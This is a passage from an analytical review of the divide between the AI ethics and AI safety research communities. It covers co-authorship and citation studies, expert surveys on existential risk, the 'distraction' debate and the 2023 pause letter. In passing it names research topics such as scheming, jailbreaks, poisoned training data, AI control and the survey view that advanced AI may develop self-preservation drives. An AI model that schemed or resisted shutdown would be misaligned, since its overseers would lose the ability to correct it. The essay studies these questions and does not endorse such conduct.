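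If an engineer and a lawyer can translate each other's descriptions in these two cases, it is false that their disciplines never can, but it does not follow that they usually can. Both cases are unusually favourable, because researchers had inside access to the hospital's data and to the agents' transcripts. More importantly, both harms had already happened and left records, and the disciplines are most likely to disagree about evidence for harms that have not happened yet. A proper test would have practitioners judge each other's restatements across many cases chosen in advance.

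## How separate the two research communities are

Researchers can count how often people in AI ethics and AI safety write papers together, discuss each other's arguments or study the same harms. Three large studies of this kind appeared between December 2025 and November 2026. All three found a wide separation, but they drew the boundary between the fields in different places, and several of their best-known figures depend on that choice.

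### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published from 2020 to 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers on other subjects, which left 6,442. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, using the keywords from all of each author's papers.

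| | Safety | Ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,442 papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| 4,564 authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

They then built a network linking any two of these 4,564 authors who had written a paper together. In this network, 83.1% of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. This share measures homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Of safety authors' links, 73.5% were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors.

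A network can have high homophily by chance, for example if nearly everyone in it works on safety. To rule this out, Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two null models, which are randomized networks where an author's field has no influence on who works with whom. The first kept every link but shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. The second kept each author's number of links but chose their partners at random. They made 1,000 versions of each, and the real network's homophily was too high to be plausibly due to chance.

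It is still puzzling that 83.1% of links stay within one field when 51% of the authors work in both. A possible explanation is that the published percentages leave out these mixed authors, because a hypothetical network without them gives exactly the same percentages. Suppose the network has 882 links between safety authors, 682 between ethics authors and 318 between the two groups. Safety authors then have 882 of their 1,200 links with each other (73.5%), ethics authors have 682 of their 1,000 (68.2%), and 1,564 of all 1,882 links stay within a field (83.1%). The percentages that Roytburg and Miller give for a similar network of papers fit the same pattern.

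Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% covers fewer than half of the authors in the network. If they assigned them, an author with six safety keywords and five ethics keywords counts as a safety researcher, and her papers with someone similar count as collaboration within safety. Authors do prefer to work within their own field, since those in my imaginary network would do so only about 51% of the time if they chose partners at random. But the figure doesn't show that four out of five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one side, as Roytburg and Miller describe it.

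The 51% figure may overstate how many authors work in both areas. "Validation" is on the list of safety keywords, so a fairness paper that mentions validating its results can count as mixed, and so can its authors. Authors with more papers also have more chances to use a keyword from each list. If every author had exactly two papers, drawn at random from the whole collection, about 59% would be mixed. The actual share is lower even though many of these authors have written more than two papers, so researchers do specialise, but many also cross the boundary at some point.

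### Bridges and distances

According to the abstract of Roytburg and Miller's paper, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In the results section, the 5% refers to authors rather than papers. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and the 5% of authors with the most links appeared in 88.1% of these chains.

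The null models show almost the same dependence on a few researchers. The best-connected 5% carried 86.4% of the chains when labels were shuffled and 77.0% when partners were random. Most of the concentration arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share carried by the top 1% from 58% to zero. The share also fell to zero in both null models.

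Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which is better evidence that the fields rely on a few people to connect them. Prolific authors apparently do a disproportionate share of the work that spans both fields.

The two communities look less separate when measured by the distance between authors. A chain of at most five links connects 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another randomly chosen ethics researcher. This may be because AI ethics draws on many disciplines.

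Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, journals and company reports, where much safety research appears. They also point out that co-authorship measures active collaboration, but people can learn a lot from papers by authors they have never worked with.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main ethics conferences up to July 2025. The 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers, including preprints.

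They gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first, engagement, measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or with the tension between the fields. The second, integration, measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that cites the other field in passing scores 2 for engagement, and one that makes the other field's positions its central topic scores 4. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

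| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% (24) | 2.7% (48) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% (21) | 2.1% (38) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% (26) | 0.3% (6) |

Coexistence papers include concerns from both fields but avoid the disagreements between them. Critical bridging papers examine the disagreements while looking for common ground, and radical confrontation papers attack the other field's position. Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total, while 72 papers showed coexistence, 59 critical bridging and 32 radical confrontation. The count excludes 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

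Most papers in both fields never mentioned the other field, including 60% of AI safety papers and 75% of AI ethics papers. Most of the mentions that did occur were superficial. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were more likely to favor coexistence or try to connect the two.

The difference in tone may partly reflect where people publish. The ethics conferences accept critical essays, while a safety researcher who wants to attack AI ethics may do it on a forum, which the study did not cover. Confrontation is also a broad category, and the two scores do not distinguish a fair refutation from an attempt to discredit someone. The category includes, for example, the argument that people who fear losing control of AI systems assume the systems work, when deployed systems often don't. This is a substantive objection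 that a safety researcher could answer with evidence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a low score means only that a paper did not discuss them. Someone writing about a faster way to detect corrupted training data may have no reason to mention discrimination. To tell whether 95.4% is unusually high, we would need the same figure for other neighbouring fields, or for two topics within AI ethics, such as privacy and fairness.

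A language model assigned the scores, and the researchers scored 272 papers themselves to check it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, the researchers then read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The first two figures are the better guide to the model's reliability, because they compare its scores with those the researchers gave before reading its reasons.

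Only 100 of the checked papers came from the roughly 3,360 that the model had first classified as disengaged. Even if the model classified all 100 correctly, its true error rate across the 3,360 could be as high as 3%, or about 100 missed papers. The study found only 163 papers in the other three modes combined, so these totals are rough, but disengagement would still be by far the largest group.

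Papers that engage with the other field, whether to cooperate or to disagree, often discuss whose values a model should follow. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning as a way to reduce risk, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, in which developers train a model on people's preferences, appeared in 38% of confrontation papers and 10% of disengaged ones. No bridging or confrontation paper dealt with robustness against attack, although a fifth of disengaged papers did. A large body of engineering work therefore involves neither cooperation nor disagreement between the fields.

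### How much depends on the definition of safety

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% each year, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025.

Safety and ethics researchers mostly publish at the same conferences. General conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers, so separate venues cannot explain much of the divide. They do help explain why safety researchers may miss work on race, because the three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers focused on race.

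Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They put general work on reliability in a separate class. Of the 1,882 papers in both datasets that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27.3% as safety and most of the rest as reliability or ordinary machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so they cover much the same research on AI ethics but largely different research on AI safety.

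This definition affects how fast safety research appears to grow. Few researchers were studying highly capable systems in 2020, so safety research starts from almost nothing and rises steeply once chatbots arrive. If the definition had included work on robustness and explanation, safety research would have started higher and probably grown more slowly.

Silva and Oduro found that 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 77.8% of ethics abstracts. The way they classified papers and harms affects these figures. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so a high figure for ethics was almost guaranteed. They usually counted work on social bias in language models as ethics, which took some of the papers most likely to mention people out of the safety class. They also did not count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if it mentioned only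 catastrophic risk, so a safety paper that warned of human extinction could fall among the 88.7% counted as mentioning no such harm.

Within safety research, the share of abstracts that mentioned harm to people varied by topic, from 2% for interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings, to 22% for red-teaming and 46% for auditing. Interpretability researchers may have no particular victim in mind. The overall share barely changed as the field grew, rising from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

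Silva and Oduro used some measures that depend less on their definitions. They recorded the words each abstract used for a harm, regardless of the paper's field. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. This was true even when safety measures caused the harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English, and presented this as an ethical problem. A safety researcher could equally call it a failed safeguard, so research on the same fault is split between two literatures because they describe it differently.

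Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about catastrophic risk, partly because that count covers just four topics: scheming (14 papers), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), control, which means containing a model that may be working against its developers (2), and biological risk (1). The narrow definition of safety does not explain the low number, since a broader one would add papers on robustness and make the share even smaller. Each paper has one main topic, so research on supervising systems more capable than people falls outside the 28. Adding that topic, the mathematical theory of agents, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models raises the total to 181 papers, or 8.3%. The count also excludes research that companies and non-profits publish themselves, because it includes only papers from the ten conferences.

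Safety researchers rarely use evidence from participants, deployed systems or audits, but many do more than calculate automated metrics. Researchers design attacks on models in 21.4% of safety papers, compared with 3.5% of ethics papers.

### Why experts disagree about the danger

These counts don't measure what researchers believe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that its makers can always turn it off. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

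Field compared safety researchers with other academics and with engineers in industry, and had no separate category for people in AI ethics, so these clusters do not correspond to AI ethics and AI safety. Some answers also fit neither camp. One respondent said it was a misconception that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harms to society.

The respondents agreed with each other more than the two clusters suggest. About 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought that a danger deserves serious research even if people exaggerate it.

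Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. He asked respondents about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Among respondents familiar with research on supervising highly capable systems, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

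The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field gave respondents either a short text on AI risk or a neutral article and found no clear difference in how the two groups' views changed. This result does not support his explanation, although a few minutes' reading is a poor test of what years of study might do.

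Only about 10% of the 1,090 people emailed for the survey responded, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, and most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The safety researchers' average answers are therefore very uncertain.

Longer discussion has not produced agreement either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments about threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither side materially changed the other's views.

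The Forecasting Research Institute followed this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the 22 participants as forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the risk from AI over the next century. Timing seems to be part of the disagreement. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which draws on an interview about the institute's work, reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

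People often keep their views in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Separation and incommensurability

The forecasters stated their beliefs as probabilities of the same events, so they could understand each other's claims and measure the gap between them. They still disagreed, so persistent disagreement does not necessarily mean that two views are incommensurable.

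Publishing patterns are also a poor sign of whether researchers understand each other. Heart surgeons and eye surgeons seldom write papers together, but they share standards of proof and can follow each other's results. An engineer and a lawyer could write papers together while using "system" in conflicting ways. Money, careers and friendships may also keep researchers apart, including through the forums and funders that Ahmed and colleagues describe in AI safety.

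The mixed authors and the 59 bridging papers count against the strongest version of the claim, that people in the two fields cannot understand each other. They are weaker evidence against the version Kuhn came to defend, in which a few connected terms resist translation but people can learn both languages. An author who publishes on fairness one year and jailbreaks the next may know both languages without translating between them. The confrontation papers would allow a better test. Researchers could show each paper's account of the other field to the people it criticises and ask whether they recognise their position. If they do, the two sides probably understand each other and disagree about the facts or about what matters.

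In both ethics and safety, about three quarters of the papers that engage with or integrate the other field raised doubts about what tests and other evidence can establish (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh relied on a language model for this count and did not check it independently). One ethics paper complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. A safety paper found that a method for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead be detecting words such as "not". Both objections concern whether a test measures what its makers claim, which suggests that the two fields share at least that standard of evidence.

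Publication counts cannot show whether people can rank the harms on a shared scale, because nobody in these datasets had to choose which harm to prevent. A researcher may study hiring bias because she thinks it matters most, or because her supervisor had a grant for it.

Separation could still cause incommensurability later. Kuhn, who compared the process to the formation of species, argued that groups that train apart gradually come to sort the same things into conflicting categories. If students of AI safety read only about what models do and students of AI ethics read only about who is harmed, each group may eventually find the other's categories unusable. There are some signs that the two fields are moving closer together, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers now also study jailbreaks and poisoned training data, which used to be typical subjects of safety research.

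## Does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers at ten AI conferences for the first time. Some critics think concern about extinction takes attention or resources away from people whom AI already harms. This distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so it could be true or false whether or not the danger of extinction is real.

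People who say that concern about extinction distracts from present harms may mean that warnings about extinction make the public care less about those harms, take up news coverage, divert research money, or use up legislators' time. Each claim needs its own evidence because one can be true without the others. For example, voters might worry about bias and extinction equally even if their legislature has time for only one AI bill.

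### The argument in 2023

Before ChatGPT was released, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* made the same argument in an editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

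The law professor Ryan Calo made the argument more fully in Undark that month, after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement calling extinction risk a global priority. He thought most of them were sincere, but he asked who would gain. A company that tackles bias, surveillance, job losses and energy use has to spend money and staff on them. He suspected that it would need only some vague white papers, a few workshops and donations to friendly laboratories to "mitigate the risk of extinction". A technology that could end humanity also sounds too important for any business or government to ignore. Calo accepted that society could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but he wrote that in practice "money and attention are finite", and that the signatories seemed to admit this by using the word "priority".

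Other critics that year also objected to the evidence. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that "AI doomers" were citing "junk science" to direct the world's attention to a fantasy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* said that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to people the technology affects today.

Calo argues that fear of extinction helps companies avoid expensive rules, whereas The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* describes how it could help the biggest companies obtain rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that the US government license companies to train AI models, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, called such licences "a kinda moat". Both could happen, but a critic who treats support for regulation and resistance to it as equally good proof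 that companies are exploiting the fear has no way to test that claim. Not every large company played up the danger, either. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions, a position close to the distraction argument.

### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and let nobody take part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

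One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

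The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment for multiple testing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the adjustment, chance alone would produce three or four false positives.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (1–5) | Study 2 (1–10) | Study 3 (1–5) | Study 3 (1–10) |
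|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28* | – | +0.25* | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18* | – | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | – | +0.36 | – | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | – | −0.42 | – | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make people think it was less capable of causing immediate harms, and may have made them think it was more capable.

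Only the −0.42 in the second study fits the distraction argument. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because most things look small beside the end of humanity. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. In the larger third study the estimate was +0.11, and its P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely there. The studies differed, however, in that participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance.

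Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which suggests that a ten-point scale captures little of the difference between a biased decision and human extinction.

These results are good evidence against the claim that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They don't test the claims about news, money and legislation, because a participant can give both kinds of harm a nine, while an editor has one front page and a committee has a limited number of hearing days. The control group also read nothing, whereas in a real newspaper an extinction story might take space from one about a wrongful arrest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence about individuals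 that leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### News coverage

Extinction takes up a fairly small part of the news about AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 reported harms, which they sorted into categories with a language model. An article could fall into more than one category.

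| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk did. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

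In a check against human coders, the model that sorted the harms put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. An average over nearly three years could also hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction dominated the front pages, and those may have been the weeks when politicians were paying attention.

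Such figures are easy to misread. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same team, finds the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in 20.0% of American articles, and discrimination and toxic content in 20.2%. But the first category includes both extinction and ordinary unreliability. Left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction.

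Neither study shows what the outlets would have printed in place of the roughly 1,180 articles that mentioned existential risk. If each had replaced an article about a present harm, the loss would be noticeable but modest. Coverage of present harms may instead have increased if the fear of extinction persuaded editors to hire AI reporters.

Search data from 2023 fit the second possibility slightly better. Swoboda and colleagues cite a review from that year which found that searches for most prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose after extinction became a major news story in the spring. In the review's estimates, interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and reduce searches for copyright, while most other effects were close to zero. These estimates are weak, because a new chatbot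 or a lawsuit could affect several kinds of search at once.

### Research money

The same review found no sign that foundations had abandoned AI ethics. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings had become famous, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 figures could have missed a slower change, but more recent announcements don't suggest one. According to *AI Ethics Grants*, a guide from the grants service Granted AI, ten foundations including Ford launched Humanity AI in October 2025, with $500 million to spend over five years.

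On the safety side, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, including about $29 million (86%) for AI. The author sorted the 89 recipients by looking at their websites. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is more than three times that $29 million, but its money need not all go to research on harms, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is only one of several funds that support AI safety.

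Funding for work on extinction risk and funding for work on present harms can both grow while one takes money from the other, if the other would have grown faster without it. Detecting this requires knowing where donors' money would otherwise have gone. Much of the safety money comes from people who were never likely to fund bias audits. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, and most of its grants go towards reducing existential risk from AI. If he lost interest in AI, he might fund work on pandemics rather than bias audits.

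Foundations with broad aims are more likely to have to choose between funding work on extinction and work on present harms. In 2026 the Packard Foundation's programme for just societies, democracy and rights gave $150,000 to support the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page. A group working on discrimination could plausibly have applied to the same programme. One small grant is very little evidence, but a study of such programmes would test the argument much better than funding totals for the whole field.

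### Legislators' time

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

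Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Calo's argument is a partial answer to this, since an AI company can present its product's danger as a sign of ability, which a cigarette company cannot do.

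Their main evidence on legislation comes from California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller, specialised models. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they grant that some distraction could occur. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The few laws the paper cites show that politicians can act on present harms while people are talking about extinction, but they don't show how many bills on discrimination went unwritten for lack of time.

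Where protection against present harms has since weakened, the recorded reasons had little to do with extinction. Colorado dropped its legal duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination after a lawsuit challenged the term as too vague, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, citing late technical standards. These recorded reasons are incomplete, because legislators seldom say when they have lost interest in a subject.

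*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on better data, from a project that scored more than 1,000 laws, proposals and other documents on how fully each covers 24 kinds of risk. Researchers could use these scores to check whether documents that added coverage of dangerous capabilities after 2023 covered discrimination less than similar documents did. This comparison would not measure how much time people spent on each risk, and it would miss bills that were never drafted.

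### When a trade-off is real

Concern about extinction takes resources away from work on present harms if both draw on a fixed budget, the same people or money could have gone to either, and the two need different remedies. A company's safety department meets all three conditions if it has $10 million for all its work, engineers who can do both jobs, and separate projects for bias and loss of control.

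The total attention given to AI is often not fixed. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI a month, 60 of them about present harms. Public alarm then leads it to run 120, including 15 about extinction. If it divides the other 105 as before, 63 will be about present harms. That is three more than before, but a critic who looks only at their share of coverage, which has fallen from 60% to 52.5%, would call this distraction.

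Effort may also be hard to redirect. A lawyer who brings discrimination cases cannot easily take over an experiment on a model's internal workings, and the engineer who runs the experiment probably could not handle the cases well. But a student choosing a doctoral topic could choose either kind of work, so competition for people may take years to appear.

Some remedies help with both present harms and extinction risk. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and labelling requirements, which could also protect people from today's systems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present social and political harms can make other existential risks worse, so reducing those harms can help prevent catastrophe. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, make a similar case for working on current problems. But some remedies for present harms might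 do little about loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data.

Remedies can also conflict, and more money will not remove the trade-off. Strict licensing, for example, might reduce the number of companies that can build dangerous models but give the remaining ones more power over workers and customers.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 LessWrong post, says that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false, and cites Hoes and Gilardi. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot support such a general rule, because none of the three conditions applies to a participant filling in a rating scale. Present harms can also compete with one another. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that corporate initiatives and technical research have covered other AI risks at the expense of addiction and the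 loss of human skills, both of which could already be happening.

### The reverse claim

People who fear extinction sometimes suggest that attention to present harms reduces preparation for a catastrophe. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why society shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He and Matthew Connelly argue in *Nature and the machines* that the *Nature* editorial failed to consider the enormous damage it could do if it was wrong and persuaded governments to ignore a real danger.

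The evidence that attention to present harms crowds out concern about extinction is no better. News articles mention societal risks about seven times as often as existential ones, but heavy coverage of one risk doesn't prove that it displaced coverage of another. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read only about immediate dangers, but their article reports only the effects of the extinction headlines. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that concern builds support for regulating AI in general, it could help people who want to prevent a catastrophe. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so an independent team should repeat the test.

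Coefficient Giving says that AI safety is underfunded for the size of the risk, and compares it with climate change, which received roughly $9–15 billion from philanthropists in 2023. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of AI safety, and low funding for the field does not show that the money went to AI ethics instead. Newsom's veto looks like a better example of one concern displacing the other, because he complained that the bill neglected smaller models. But he also cited the cost to industry, and California passed a law on catastrophic risk the following year.

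According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee that issued the warning still said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. A government could follow the committee's advice and also fund such indicators.

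Price and Connelly's point about the consequences of error applies whether a government overestimates or underestimates the risk of catastrophe. It could leave people without protection from discrimination by preparing for a catastrophe that never comes, or lose far more by ignoring a real danger. To compare these mistakes, it would need to know how likely each is and how much funding for one problem actually reduces funding for the other.

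## How the split has shaped policy and public argument

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety became widely public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has since collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and whether people should automate every job, develop minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. They also wanted new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

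The first work cited in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four criticized the letter in a reply from DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. In their view, the letter addressed none of the existing harms, including worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to document their training data and answer for what their systems produce, and they wanted the people most affected to have a say.

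This criticism was partly unfair. The signatories' first question was about propaganda, and they wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But they did not mention discrimination, or the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering model output. The two groups also disagreed about the cause of the danger. The signatories feared systems that nobody could understand or control, while Bender, Gebru and their colleagues held the builders responsible and thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted the blame onto machines.

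The Future of Life Institute answered its critics on the day of the DAIR reply. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff listed discrimination among the present harms that concerned them, pointed to their support for the EU's AI Act, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people don't have. The FAQs did not fully answer her complaint, because a person can agree that both kinds of harm matter and still object to which one the letter put first.

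Signing the letter was poor evidence of what someone feared, and critics who took the signatories for longtermists were often wrong about them. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories' worries included misinformation, job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of power, a list that overlaps heavily with the one in the DAIR reply. The study was a student project without peer review and had a low response rate, so it is weak evidence about the other signatories.

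*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the row over the letter as a sign of "a nascent, identity-based conflict" between people concerned about existing harms and people concerned about future ones. That would help explain why the two groups spent so little time on their shared support for more transparency and stronger regulation.

### One sentence about extinction

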